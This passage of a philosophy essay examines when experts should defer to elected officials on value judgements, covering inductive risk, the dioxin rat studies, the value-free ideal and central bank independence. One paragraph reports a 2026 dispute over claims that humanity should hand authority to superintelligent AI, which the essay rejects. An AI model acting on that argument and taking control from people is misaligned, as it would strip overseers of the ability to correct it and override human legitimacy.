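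The second step is Estlund's acceptability requirement. It disqualifies some points of view, such as the belief that one's own race is entitled to rule the others, but many mistaken views still qualify. For example, Estlund argues that even if the pope had direct access to God's will, this would not make it permissible to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Unlike the equality argument for deference, Estlund's argument does not assume that experts are no better qualified than other citizens, so discovering real moral experts would not refute it.

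But some qualified people also doubt that majorities choose well, and a majority that wins a vote rules over the minority. If reasonable doubt defeats a claim to rule, majority rule seems to fail along with rule by the wise. Estlund replies that unequal voting rights go further than majority rule, because they formally and permanently subject some citizens to certain others. That extra subjection needs its own justification, and without one the default is that nobody has such power over others.

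According to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan, Jason Brennan thinks that taking the vote away from uninformed and irrational citizens would be less unjust than universal suffrage. Brennan needs to claim only that incompetence is a reason to deny someone power over others, not that expertise entitles anyone to rule. Estlund can answer that any test of competence would be as controversial as any list of the wise.

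Both replies depend on who counts as qualified. If nearly everyone does, somebody will reject democracy as well. If only people with excellent judgement do, they might agree on who is wise. Estlund needs a standard somewhere in between. He admits that only some versions of the requirement would support his argument, and he never fully specifies which points of view are qualified. It is fair to suspect that he chose the requirement partly because it leads to his conclusion.

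Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* argues against rule by experts without relying on Estlund's acceptability requirement. He argues that an expert's authority can be justified only as a remedy for other people's unreliability, and that it fails as a remedy if following the expert leaves them with much the same problem. People who are bad at weighing schooling against infections may be just as bad at telling who weighs them well. This is McGrath's difficulty about checking moral judgement, and it gives Estlund's conclusion support beyond the acceptability requirement.

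That conclusion is hardest to defend when the stakes are high. Peter thinks that the case for democracy weakens as mistakes become more serious, provided there is real expertise and an authority that people can trust to act on it.

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies quarrelled over whether machines might one day meet those conditions. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent AI, which would far surpass human intelligence. Mills attributed the reasoning to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among others: once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical, and self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers are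 an early example. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly opposed giving up human control. If Estlund is right, the conclusion does not follow even if AI has these abilities, because better judgement does not give a machine or a philosopher authority. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) described Amodei's reply, which was close to Estlund's position. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, said society should never sacrifice legitimacy for efficiency or security, and distinguished an AI that governs from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report, which had quoted him as wanting to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. The self-driving car resembles Estlund's doctor because a passenger agrees to the ride. Amodei's distinction helps less with a task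 like allocating intensive-care beds, because an AI that does this is also making a political value judgement on behalf of patients who may never have agreed to its ranking.

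## Can technical advice be kept free of value judgements?

The epidemiologist can defer to the minister on values only if she can keep her own values out of her technical advice. If her values affect her estimate, she has made part of his decision before he sees the figures. For much of the twentieth century, most philosophers of science thought scientists could avoid this by following the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should play no part in deciding which factual claims to accept.

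The ideal excludes a scientist's values only when she judges what the evidence supports. An epidemiologist may still study school closures because she cares about children, and she may refuse on moral grounds to infect volunteers. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *The Rightful Place of Science* (2021), identifies three ideas behind this restriction: wanting a claim to be true is no evidence for it; scientists have their own standards for choosing between theories, such as explanatory power; and people on opposite sides of a political dispute can both rely on science because it favours neither. Douglas accepts that values are not evidence, but thinks that scientific standards often leave the choice open and that the authority of science has sources besides neutrality.

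### Rudner's argument

By the early 1950s, several writers had argued that science involves values because scientists choose which problems to study, or because they are human and have biases. The American philosopher Richard Rudner thought these arguments were frail. A scientist chooses a problem before the inquiry starts, and a good scientist tries to suppress a bias. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, set out to show that even a perfect scientist would need values in the reasoning itself:

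1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner thought we would want a lot of evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill people. We would accept much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists needed to be that the first atomic bomb explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they did not require a higher probability. He was most curious about whether they had consciously considered the question.

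A short calculation makes the fourth step more precise. Let *p* be the probability that a product is safe. Wrongly clearing a dangerous product costs L1, wrongly withholding a safe one costs L2, and a correct decision costs nothing. The expected loss from clearing the product is then (1 − *p*) × L1, and the expected loss from withholding it is *p* × L2. Clearing it is better when

> *p* > L1 / (L1 + L2)

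Suppose two testers agree that, given the evidence, the product is 95 percent likely to be safe. One thinks that wrongly clearing it would be 99 times as bad as wrongly withholding it, and the other thinks 9 times as bad.

| Cost of wrongly clearing (L2 = 1) | Probability of safety needed | Expected loss if cleared | Expected loss if withheld | Verdict at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.99 | 4.95 | 0.95 | Withhold |
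| 9 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.95 | Clear |

The testers agree on all the facts but reach opposite verdicts. If either tells a minister only that the product "is safe" or "has not been shown to be safe", the minister receives a value judgement along with the technical one and cannot separate them. In the case of the Manhattan Project, if the chain reaction would have been a billion times as bad as cancelling the test, the physicists needed to be certain, to within about one part in a billion, that it would not happen.

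Many scientists inherit a rule instead of consciously doing this calculation, and Rudner did not claim otherwise. He quoted a statistics textbook that said researchers commonly used significance levels of 5 percent, 1 percent and 0.3 percent, and that nothing was sacred about these numbers. (A significance level is the rate at which a test would report an effect if there were none, so a 5 percent level does not mean that a positive result has a 95 percent chance of being true.) Rudner thought that scientists who ignored such choices left part of their method uncontrolled, and that being objective meant being precise about the values they had used.

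### Can experts just report the probability?

The obvious reply is that the testers should have reported only the 0.95. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements. He concluded that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept them, and let other people decide what to do with those probabilities.

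In Jeffrey's main example, a scientist must decide how sure to be that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus before accepting that hypothesis. The hypothesis doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine. A doctor may want to give it to children, while a vet may want to give it to pet monkeys. With the invented figures above, the doctor might need a probability of 0.99 and the vet 0.90, so if the probability is 0.95, the vet should use the batch and the doctor should not. A scientist who simply accepts the hypothesis misleads the doctor, and one who rejects it misleads the vet. Always using the strictest standard would not help, because it would be too strict for everyone else. The problem is worse for a law of physics, which people may rely on in countless decisions where mistakes have different consequences.

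This would suit the deference thesis well, because the expert supplies *p* and the minister supplies the costs. If *p* is 0.95, the expert could tell him that he should clear the product only if he thinks wrongly clearing it is less than 19 times as bad as wrongly withholding it. She can say this without a view on whether the true ratio is 9 or 99.

Jeffrey admitted that his proposal had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes hypotheses probable, and it would be hard to apply even with one. It is also very different from ordinary science. Textbooks, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

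Rudner had anticipated the proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, and must have decided that the evidence for that hypothesis was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted the problem among the most serious difficulties for his view and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it. If the tester has to give a probability that her probability is right, and then a probability for that, it is unclear where she can stop.

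The regress may be less serious than it looks. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, draw on work by Henschen to argue that researchers in a well-run study can put bounds on random error and reasonably stop after a few steps. But the tester's figure of 0.95 also depends on her choice of model. Suppose one defensible model of the product gives 0.95 and another gives 0.85. A minister who needs 0.90 would clear the product on the first figure and withhold it on the second. If the tester reports only one model's result, she has probably settled the matter for him, even though she has accepted no hypothesis about whether the product is safe.

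### Values in the data

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) showed that choices like this arise long before anyone writes a conclusion. The philosopher Carl Hempel, who introduced the term inductive risk, had discussed it only in the decision to accept or reject a theory. In research on dioxins, a class of industrial pollutants, Douglas found it earlier, when researchers chose a statistical test, classified the data and interpreted the results.

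In the tests, researchers fed rats different doses of dioxin for two years and compared their cancer rates with those of rats that had received none. A strict significance level reduces false alarms, which would lead to needless regulation and costs for industry. But it makes the researchers more likely to miss a real effect, which would leave the public exposed. They can reduce both errors only by running a better experiment, and Douglas cites an estimate that a two-year study with just 200 rats cost about $3 million. So they have to decide how to balance the two.

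Classifying the data was just as difficult. In 1978, Richard Kociba and colleagues at Dow Chemical published a study that became central to dioxin regulation. Pathologists examined its slides of female rats' livers at least three times. Robert Squire re-examined them in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency. In 1990, a panel of seven pathologists re-examined them at the paper industry's request, using a newer classification system. Douglas compared how many rats were classified as having liver tumours in each reading.

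| Daily dose (nanograms per kg of body weight) | 1978 reading | 1980 reading | 1990 reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

Pathologists who examined the same slides from a single experiment counted 27 rats with tumours at the middle dose in one reading and 9 in another. The seven pathologists on the 1990 panel disagreed among themselves and settled doubtful cases by majority vote. According to Douglas, Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the panel's reading.

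In all three readings, tumours were significantly more common at the two higher doses, and the differences between the readings do not show that any pathologist favoured a client. But a pathologist who counts every borderline growth as a tumour will tend to make dioxin look more dangerous than one who counts none. Concealing which rats had received dioxin would normally reduce this problem, but it could not remove it here because most of the borderline growths came from rats on the higher doses, whose livers were visibly damaged.

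The last choice was what to assume about low doses. Toxicologists traditionally assume that a poison is harmless below some threshold, but research on radiation suggested that even a tiny dose can cause cancer, though with a low probability. The rat data could not show which assumption was right for dioxin. If the lowest dose caused cancer in an extra 1 percent of animals, a group of 50 would have on average half an extra case, too few to detect. But almost all the rats that developed tumours at the middle dose in the 1990 reading also had liver damage, and if the damage had caused the tumours, there might well be a threshold. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as those that did not, such as the United States.

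Government agencies often divide this work into risk assessment, which scientists do, and risk management, which officials do. In *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal*, Hicks (2023) calls the resulting appearance of value-freedom a façade, because it depends on pretending that only the managers need to think about consequences. The dioxin case supports this. A minister can decide how much cancer risk to accept at a given dose, but if the scientists have assumed, without telling him, that doses below some threshold cause no cancer, he may believe there is no risk to weigh.

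### Weighing errors without wishful thinking

Douglas argues that values can enter research in this way without letting scientists find whatever they want. In *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning*, written after the dioxin paper, she distinguishes a direct role for values, in which people treat a preference as a reason to believe something, from an indirect role, in which values affect only how much evidence people require. She compares an expert to someone deciding whether to shout "Fire!" in a building. A false alarm may injure people in the rush to escape, but waiting for certainty may trap them. The person should weigh both dangers, though neither is evidence of a fire.

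A pathologist who reports more tumours because she dislikes the paper industry uses her values directly, and Douglas would call her biased. If she counts borderline growths as tumours because missing a cancer would be worse than a false alarm, she uses her values indirectly. One sign of the difference is that values used indirectly matter less as new evidence reduces uncertainty, whereas a biased expert holds on to her conclusion.

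That test requires further evidence, and a minister may have to decide before there is any. Until then, both pathologists could record the same result for the same slide. Uygun Tunç and Tunç doubt that the distinction can keep out wishful thinking.

Even if it can, the pathologist's view of how to weigh public health against costs to industry still affects the regulation. That is a political value judgement, and voters did not choose her to make it. Douglas wants experts to weigh such consequences openly, so that others can see their reasoning. This would improve accountability, but the expert would still be making the judgement instead of the minister.

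### Hedging

The philosopher Gregor Betz defends the value-free ideal by arguing that advisers don't have to give definite answers, as Rudner and Douglas seem to assume they do. A toxicologist doesn't have to say whether dioxin is safe below a certain dose. She can report the results of two models, one that implies a threshold and one that doesn't, and say that there isn't enough evidence to choose between them. She also doesn't have to decide which borderline growths on the slides are tumours. She can calculate the risk with all of them counted as tumours and again with none counted.

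Betz thinks an expert need not attach a probability to everything. She can say that an outcome is possible, that nobody has ruled it out, or that the evidence is very poor. A sufficiently cautious statement may be as certain as the claim that coal burns, and Betz thinks any remaining doubt about such claims makes no practical difference. His main example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC advises its authors to match the form of a statement to the state of knowledge, from a plain admission that scientists understand a process poorly to a full probability distribution.

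This is a better answer than Jeffrey's because it works when nobody can defend a single probability. But an expert still has to decide how far to hedge. In the IPCC's vocabulary, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent and "very likely" means at least 90 percent, and authors have to judge which phrase the evidence supports. The safest statement is often the least useful, because it contains so little information. "Dioxin may or may not cause cancer at low doses" is almost impossible to get wrong, but it gives a minister almost no information. A toxicologist who makes the statement more informative accepts more risk of error, so she has to decide how much risk the extra information is worth.

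### How much does the argument prove?

Most specialists now reject the value-free ideal, although Brown adds that the consensus is incomplete. Stamenkovic (2024) describes a "value-laden turn" in which philosophers have given values growing influence over every phase of research. Uygun Tunç and Tunç are among those who think the turn has gone too far.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç argue that Rudner and Douglas have shown only that scientists can be wrong, which defenders of the ideal already accept, and not that moral values should determine how much evidence is enough. Scientists usually apply a standard that their whole field shares, whatever the politics of the hypothesis. In the social sciences, studies face the same 5 percent significance level whether their results would please or annoy feminists. Particle physicists use a much stricter level than psychologists, but Uygun Tunç and Tunç attribute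 this to differences in sample sizes and in how many of the tested hypotheses are likely to be true.

They also think that adjusting the standard to fit the moral stakes would make science worse. Suppose researchers who care especially about women's health raise the significance level from 5 to 9 percent when testing whether a drug causes breast cancer. They will miss fewer real dangers but raise more false alarms, and they won't be able to justify choosing exactly 9 percent by appealing to their values. If every team did this, other scientists would struggle to compare or combine the results. Uygun Tunç and Tunç add that a significance test establishes only whether the data show a difference. Scientists need several kinds of evidence before they accept a substantive claim, such as that smoking causes cancer.

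This is a good argument for shared standards in research, which stop individual scientists from setting the standard of evidence to suit themselves. Disagreements about evidence in research also have time to resolve as more studies come in. Ministers often have to act before that happens, and the authors accept that the narrower version of the argument, about errors with foreseeable practical consequences, may hold for policy advice. A shared standard can also mislead an official. If he reads "no significant effect at the 5 percent level" as "safe", he has accepted a balance between false alarms and missed harms that nobody chose with his decision in mind.

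A less demanding version of the ideal, which Dressel discusses in *Inductive risk*, is easier to defend. On this version, scientists should avoid significant value judgements of this kind as much as possible, even if they cannot always avoid them. It would be reasonable to ask the toxicologist to use a shared method where one exists and to disclose any choice that changes the result.

Advice can contain value judgements without containing the expert's *own*, and this matters more for deference. A translator has to choose between words, but she can choose the one the speaker would want. Similarly, when the toxicologist has to decide how to count a borderline growth, she can try to use a weighting that someone with the authority to set it has chosen or would choose. Experts can do this in at least three ways.

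### Leaving the choice open

One approach combines Jeffrey's probabilities with Betz's hedges. The epidemiologist tells the minister that closing schools for four weeks would prevent between 2,000 and 9,000 infections (invented figures), and that most of the range comes from uncertainty about how often children infect adults. She also tells him which assumptions would reverse the case for closure, and he then decides how cautious to be.

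This keeps the largest value judgements with the minister, but it requires him to understand the uncertainty and have time to think about it. It also lets opponents of a policy exploit that uncertainty. Hicks points out that on almost any question, someone can make a reasonable technical case for a different method or more data, so an interested party with enough money can usually find a qualified expert to make it. A minister who wants to delay can then cite ordinary uncertainty as a reason to do nothing.

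Experts also cannot disclose every choice that shaped their advice. The philosopher Eric Winsberg, quoted in *Scientists as Epistemic Representatives*, a set of slides from the University of California, Merced, estimates that climate modelling involves thousands of methodological choices that scientists could have made differently. Many are buried in old computer code, and the scientists who run a model today may not know what all of them were, let alone whose interests they favoured.

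### Mapping the options

A minister may find it easier to compare policies than probabilities. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished an issue advocate, who tries to narrow the choice to a preferred policy, from an honest broker, who tries to widen or clarify it. An honest broker advising on schools during an epidemic might compare closing every school, closing only secondary schools, and keeping them all open with regular testing. She would estimate the infections, lost schooling and cost under each policy, but would not say which was best.

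The economist Ottmar Edenhofer and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch made a similar proposal for the IPCC, whose working group on cutting emissions Edenhofer had co-chaired. They wanted its assessments to map alternative policy pathways, including their side effects. For instance, two pathways might limit warming to the same temperature, but one might rely on nuclear power and the other on growing crops for fuel, which could raise food prices. Edenhofer and Kowarsch thought that people often revise their goals when they see what achieving them would involve, so officials cannot settle the goals first and then leave experts to find the means. *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?* (Carrier 2021) also recommends that scientists prepare several policy packages serving different social goals, treating the values behind each as premises without endorsing them.

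A map like this gives the minister alternatives and helps an opposition party or a journalist see what he rejected. But making one takes a lot of work, which may be impossible in the first week of an epidemic. The adviser also has considerable power over which options appear. If she leaves out better ventilation for classrooms because she assumes that nobody will pay for it, the minister may never consider it. Mapping also does not remove inductive risk, because the forecasts for each pathway involve hidden choices. Using the same uncertain model for every pathway could even make the comparison look more reliable than it is.

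### Using the public's values

Some choices are too small and too numerous for experts to refer to elected officials. A pathologist, for example, has to record a finding for every slide, even when the cells are hard to classify. The philosopher Andrew Schroeder proposes that when scientists cannot avoid a value judgement, they should generally use the values of the public or its representatives, which he calls democratic values, instead of their own. If a legislature has said that regulators should protect health even at considerable cost to industry, the pathologist has a reason to count borderline growths as tumours. She should do so even if she thinks the law is too strict.

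In this way, deference can extend to choices that officials never see. But it is hard to find out what the public's values are. Laws are often vague, and a pathologist cannot learn how to read a slide from a survey about health and industry. The Merced slides quote Lusk's suggestion that people could set the values through organised deliberation, and show participants in a 2014 public consultation on NASA's asteroid programme. They also quote the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, who warns that such exercises can involve only a few people at a time. People also disagree about many of these trade-offs, so someone has to decide whether to use the majority's view, an average or a range. A scientist might also reasonably refuse to build a majority's racial prejudice into her results.

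Pamuk's more basic objection is that scientists are neither qualified nor authorised to represent the public's values, because voters give that task to politicians. The objection seems right when a scientist guesses what the public wants and doesn't disclose the guess. The objection is much weaker if a minister or legislature has approved the weighting in advance, because the scientist is then acting on delegated authority, as an appointed official does. The dioxin researchers could have asked a regulator how to classify borderline growths before anyone looked at a slide, then reported whether a different rule would have changed the result.

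The three approaches work best together. An expert can ask for instructions about the choices she foresees, use the public's values for small ones that come up later, and report the range of results when a choice turns out to matter. She can then present the main policy options side by side. All of this requires officials who are willing to answer, and they have little to gain from announcing that wrongly clearing a product is 19 times as bad as wrongly withholding it. If they won't give even a rough answer, the people who test the product for safety still have to set a pass mark themselves.

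## When do elected officials lose their claim to deference?

An epidemiologist has reason to defer to a health minister on value judgements because voters can remove his government and the law gives him the decision. Neither condition always holds. A minister may ignore what voters want, give an unlawful order, act on a question the legislature has never settled, or harm people who have no vote. If he loses the right to decide, the epidemiologist should usually defer to a court, the legislature or the electorate, because they have a better claim to decide than she does.

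### Statutes, orders and demands

An official's claim to deference depends partly on the form of the instruction. In the United States, a statute normally needs majorities in two elected chambers and the president's signature, and its opponents can argue against it in public. An executive order needs only the president, acting under powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives the office, and the next president can revoke it. For example, Hilligardt's *Science as Public Service* describes a 2020 order by Donald Trump that created a new category of policy-making civil servants under closer political control, which Joe Biden revoked in 2021. A demand from an appointed official has the weakest claim, because nobody elected that official and the demand may not be in writing.

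| Instruction | Who agreed to it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Both elected chambers and, normally, the president | The legislature, or a court that finds it unconstitutional |
| Executive order | One elected president | Any later president, the legislature or a court |
| Appointed official's demand | Someone voters did not choose | A superior, the legislature or a court |

When lawful instructions conflict, the expert should follow the one with the higher democratic standing, even if it is a statute that is foolish or out of date. A president who has just won an election by promising to change an old law may be closer to public opinion than the law is, but the president can ask Congress to amend it. An expert who ignored the law in the meantime would be letting one elected official overrule several hundred.

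Appointed officials' demands gained some claim to deference in June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that presidents may dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (Sherman, 2026) reported that the court abandoned a 91-year-old precedent and overrode federal laws that required cause for dismissal. The agency heads now answer more directly to someone voters can remove. But Congress had written those protections, so the ruling strengthened one elected branch at the expense of another. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that six justices, "not the people or the Constitution", had given the president this power.

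### Ignoring public opinion

Suppose the minister promised in his campaign to keep schools open, then closes them, and polls show that most people object. He does not lose his claim to deference for this reason alone. Representatives often act on their own view of the public interest, and voters who dislike the result can remove them. The epidemiologist can read the same polls, but her training gives her no special ability to interpret them. The decision stays with the minister until voters or parliament take it away.

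If an elected official conceals a decision, or postpones the election at which voters would have judged it, voters cannot hold the official to account. Experts should instead defer to parliament, which can question or replace the official.

The public may also disapprove when experts override officials in its name. Horizons' *Science, democracy, and the terms of engagement* (2026) describes research in several European democracies, which found that citizens valued experts' independence and credentials but disapproved of their involvement in policy when it went against the citizens' own interests and values.

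### Unlawful orders and violations of rights

If the minister tells the epidemiologist to publish patients' names and a privacy statute plainly forbids it, the epidemiologist should follow the statute. Usually the law is less clear, and the minister's lawyers will have an argument that the order is legal. The epidemiologist is a layperson on legal questions, so she should defer to the courts. Until they rule, she has good reason to treat a disputed order as binding if a court could later reverse its effects, but much less reason if the effects are permanent, as they are when patients' names are published.

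A law can violate people's rights. In 1967, the Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage, which a majority of Virginians had endorsed. Before that ruling, the ban had the same democratic standing as any other state law. If the courts had upheld it, an expert would have had no higher authority to turn to, yet it is hard to believe she should have helped enforce the ban.

In *The Limits of Democratizing Science*, Schroeder tries to explain why scientists who generally use the public's values instead of their own should sometimes reject those values. Suppose researchers studying a drug's side effects ask members of the public how to treat patients' reports of pain, and are told to believe white patients but question black ones. Schroeder thinks the researchers must reject this answer, and can do so without giving up their commitment to democracy.

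Scientists' strong disagreement with the public does not justify exceptions to deference. If the public made a racist judgement about black patients, a rule based on disagreement would protect the scientists' consciences rather than the patients, and it would make rejecting the judgement optional. Schroeder doubts that the gravity of the public's mistake can justify exceptions either. Scientists disagree about which moral mistakes are grave, so they would overrule the public on different issues, and their own values would shape the research. Gravity also depends on consequences, so a famous research group, whose work has more influence, might have to reject a judgement that an obscure group should accept.

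Schroeder's own explanation runs roughly as follows:

1. Majorities have authority because democracy treats citizens as equals.
2. Racist and misogynistic values deny that some citizens are equals.
3. A majority that endorses such values undermines the source of its own authority.
4. So its endorsement gives scientists no reason to use them.

The same reasoning seems to apply to officials, since voters cannot give them authority that the voters themselves lack. This kind of failure releases the expert from deferring, but the exception is narrow. Schroeder thinks that giving little weight to animal welfare may be a very serious moral error, yet scientists who overrode the public on it would be acting undemocratically. Similarly, the epidemiologist cannot set aside the decision to reopen schools just because she thinks the minister has given far too little weight to the deaths it will cause.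 But if he told her to leave an ethnic minority's infections out of the total, she should refuse.

Mapping Ignorance's *Too much democracy in democratic science?* calls it naive to assume that scientists can tell better than the public which values conflict with the foundations of democracy, and suggests that political or legal experts should supervise scientists. Schroeder agrees that individual scientists should not decide case by case, but has no settled alternative. He also concedes that philosophers disagree about how much equality democracy requires. Some philosophers think a legitimate government must guarantee education and health care. An epidemiologist who shared that view could present almost any dispute over school closures as a dispute about equality.

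Others would give the public's values less authority from the start. Smith (2024), in *Science Policy Advising and Political Legitimacy*, agrees with critics who say accounts like Schroeder's do not adequately protect marginalised groups. Smith would rely instead on public reason, roughly the reasons that citizens with different outlooks could share. This objection has some force, because a majority can overlook a minority without holding racist values, and Schroeder's exception does not clearly cover such cases.

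### When the legislature has not spoken

A legislature sometimes leaves a value judgement to administrators on purpose. Hilligardt gives an example from the political theorist Bernardo Zacka. A US disability programme covered people whose medical condition made them unable to work. This excluded people who could do some work but had no realistic chance of being hired. After criticism, Congress told administrators to avoid turning disability benefits into unemployment benefits, but to be "realistic" about it. When administrators then decided whom to admit, they were making value judgements with Congress's permission.

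If no statute covers a question, an official who makes a demand may be using a power that voters' representatives never granted. The lack of a statute on military AI mattered in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. Wendel (2019), writing about lawyers who advise officials in areas without written law, argues that the ideal of legality still constrains them. This ideal guards against abuses of power and emphasises mutual respect between citizens and those who govern. It suggests that an official who explains a demand publicly, and would make it of anyone in the same position, has a better claim to deference than one who relies on a private threat.

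In these cases experts owe deference to the legislature instead, but legislatures can take years to act. In the first week of an epidemic, experts can reasonably act on a minister's demand provisionally, because otherwise nobody would decide. That reason weakens with each month that the minister could have asked parliament for a statute but did not.

### People who have no vote

The equality argument for deference gives foreigners and future generations no reason to accept an official's decision, because they had no vote. Yet a government that hoards scarce vaccines or permits more greenhouse gas emissions may harm them more than it harms its own voters.

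Hilligardt discusses a dispute over how much evidence the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change should require for the claims in its reports. The philosopher Stephen John argues that such bodies should apply one high standard to every claim, to maintain trust. Ahmad Elabbar replies that scientists have much less climate data on poorer regions, so a uniform standard can deprive people there of information they need. He thinks justice requires a variable standard when those people's basic interests are at stake. Hilligardt and Wilholt, in *Science and Democracy*, use the same case to argue that scientists have duties of justice as well as a duty to respond to the public's values. No national electorate could decide which standard to use on behalf of everyone who relies on the reports.

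Schroeder's account gives little guidance when a policy harms people outside the electorate. If democracy is founded on equality among fellow citizens, a government can put its own citizens first without contradicting that principle. Experts can sometimes defer instead to an international court or a body set up by treaty, but nobody can vote on behalf of people who will be born in 2150. The official's claim to deference is therefore weaker than usual, but the expert's is no stronger, since these people did not choose her either. She should at least report the harm to them, whatever weight the official then gives it.

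### Judging the public interest without a vote

Schroeder treats departures from the public's values as exceptions, but Hilligardt argues that scientists and unelected officials have to judge the public interest for themselves as part of their ordinary work. Senior officials make value judgements when they help write policies and interpret vague instructions, although in the traditional view of the civil service, politicians make those judgements and officials apply them. When politicians had full control of appointments, they often gave posts to relatives and protégés. Many Western European countries made their civil services more independent after the Second World War.

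Hilligardt defends this independence by drawing on Pierre Rosanvallon, a French political historian, and the philosopher Joseph Heath. Rosanvallon argues that elections depend on the fiction that the majority's view is the view of the whole people. He concludes that democracies also need other forms of representation. Courts represent lasting principles, and the civil service represents impartiality, which requires that nobody receive special privileges. Heath thinks civil servants should uphold efficiency, equality and liberty. In his view, they can act against clear injustices without a vote, but should let politicians balance these principles against one another.

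Hilligardt concludes that scientists can legitimately go against the public or its representatives if their institution's role and principles justify it. Voters need not have approved every judgement, as long as the institution as a whole works well under suitable rules, norms and professional standards. For example, a health agency could refuse to do the minister a favour by giving schools in his constituency extra ventilation equipment. But the minister would normally still decide between preventing infections and keeping schools open, because that decision involves balancing legitimate aims.

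The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli, whom Hilligardt quotes, argues that being useful to a democracy does not give anyone the right to impose decisions on others. This is close to Estlund's question about what makes an expert the boss. People also disagree about which principles an institution should follow and what those principles require, and Hilligardt admits that removing these disagreements from politics could lead to technocracy. Hilligardt's argument is most persuasive for an agency whose role a legislature has defined and whose decisions people can challenge, and much less persuasive for a scientist acting alone. It covers only publicly funded and regulatory science, since Hilligardt thinks different principles govern commercial research.

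### Central banks

Elected officials have deliberately handed political value judgements to experts at central banks. Central bankers decide how much unemployment to risk to lower inflation, which is the kind of trade-off that Christiano's division of labour leaves to voters. When a central bank raises interest rates, people and firms borrow and spend less, and prices eventually rise more slowly. Van 't Klooster, in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy*, cites an estimate that when the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, raises its target rate by one percentage point, industrial production falls by 4.3 percent over two years. On the same estimate, prices hardly change in that time but eventually end up 6 percent lower than they would otherwise have been.

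After Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, the pound fell and the Bank of England expected inflation to exceed its target. The Bank chose not to raise interest rates, arguing that raising them would have increased unemployment by 250,000.

The main justification for letting a central bank set interest rates, discussed in a review of Paul Tucker's *Unelected Power*, is that governments struggle to make a believable promise of low inflation. A government may promise it and then want to cut rates before an election to create jobs. Firms and workers expect this, so they raise prices and wages in advance, and the country gets inflation anyway. Officials who do not face elections can make the promise more credible, so their independence from voters, which usually counts against letting experts decide, is a reason to give them this task. The difficulty of the subject does not explain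 the arrangement, since ministers take advice on many difficult subjects.

Legislatures limit central banks' power with a legal mandate, which they can amend. But many mandates are vague. The Federal Reserve must pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but its mandate has no rule for what to do when these goals conflict. British law requires the government to define price stability each year, and New Zealand's central bank negotiates its target with the government. Most other central banks interpret their mandates themselves.

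In 1964, the economist Paul Samuelson told Congress that the United States should never have a central bank "answerable for its decisions and conduct only to its own discretion". Van 't Klooster replies that a ban on delegating political choices to unelected officials would also rule out independent competition authorities and stop voters and their representatives from choosing an independent central bank. Van 't Klooster thinks an elected government may delegate if it can show that better policy makes up for its loss of control.

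But Van 't Klooster also thinks that existing arrangements no longer pass this test. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks mostly used short-term interest rates to keep prices stable. By the end of 2018, the European Central Bank had spent 2.6 trillion euros on bonds, including those of oil and gas companies and the airline Ryanair. Such purchases raise the value of financial assets, which belong disproportionately to the richest households. Governments had approved a narrower task, so their original delegation gives weaker support to these choices. Eich (2021), in *Independence from What?*, also wants monetary policy to be more democratic. But *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* (2019) warns that forbidding central banks to make any choices about distribution would end their independence.

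Central bank independence is compatible with the deference thesis as long as the bankers stay within their mandate. A Federal Reserve governor who keeps rates higher than the president wants is deferring to Congress, which gave the decision to the bank by statute. Trump wanted large rate cuts, and tried to dismiss Governor Lisa Cook over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. His critics said he really wanted control of interest rates. In June 2026, the Supreme Court exempted the Federal Reserve from its ruling on dismissals and voted 5–4 to let Cook stay while her lawsuit continued. Elected politicians can defend this independence too. After the Democrats won control of the Senate that November, Irwin (2026) reported in *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now* that they would probably block nominees they considered too close to the administration.

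### Judging in one's own favour

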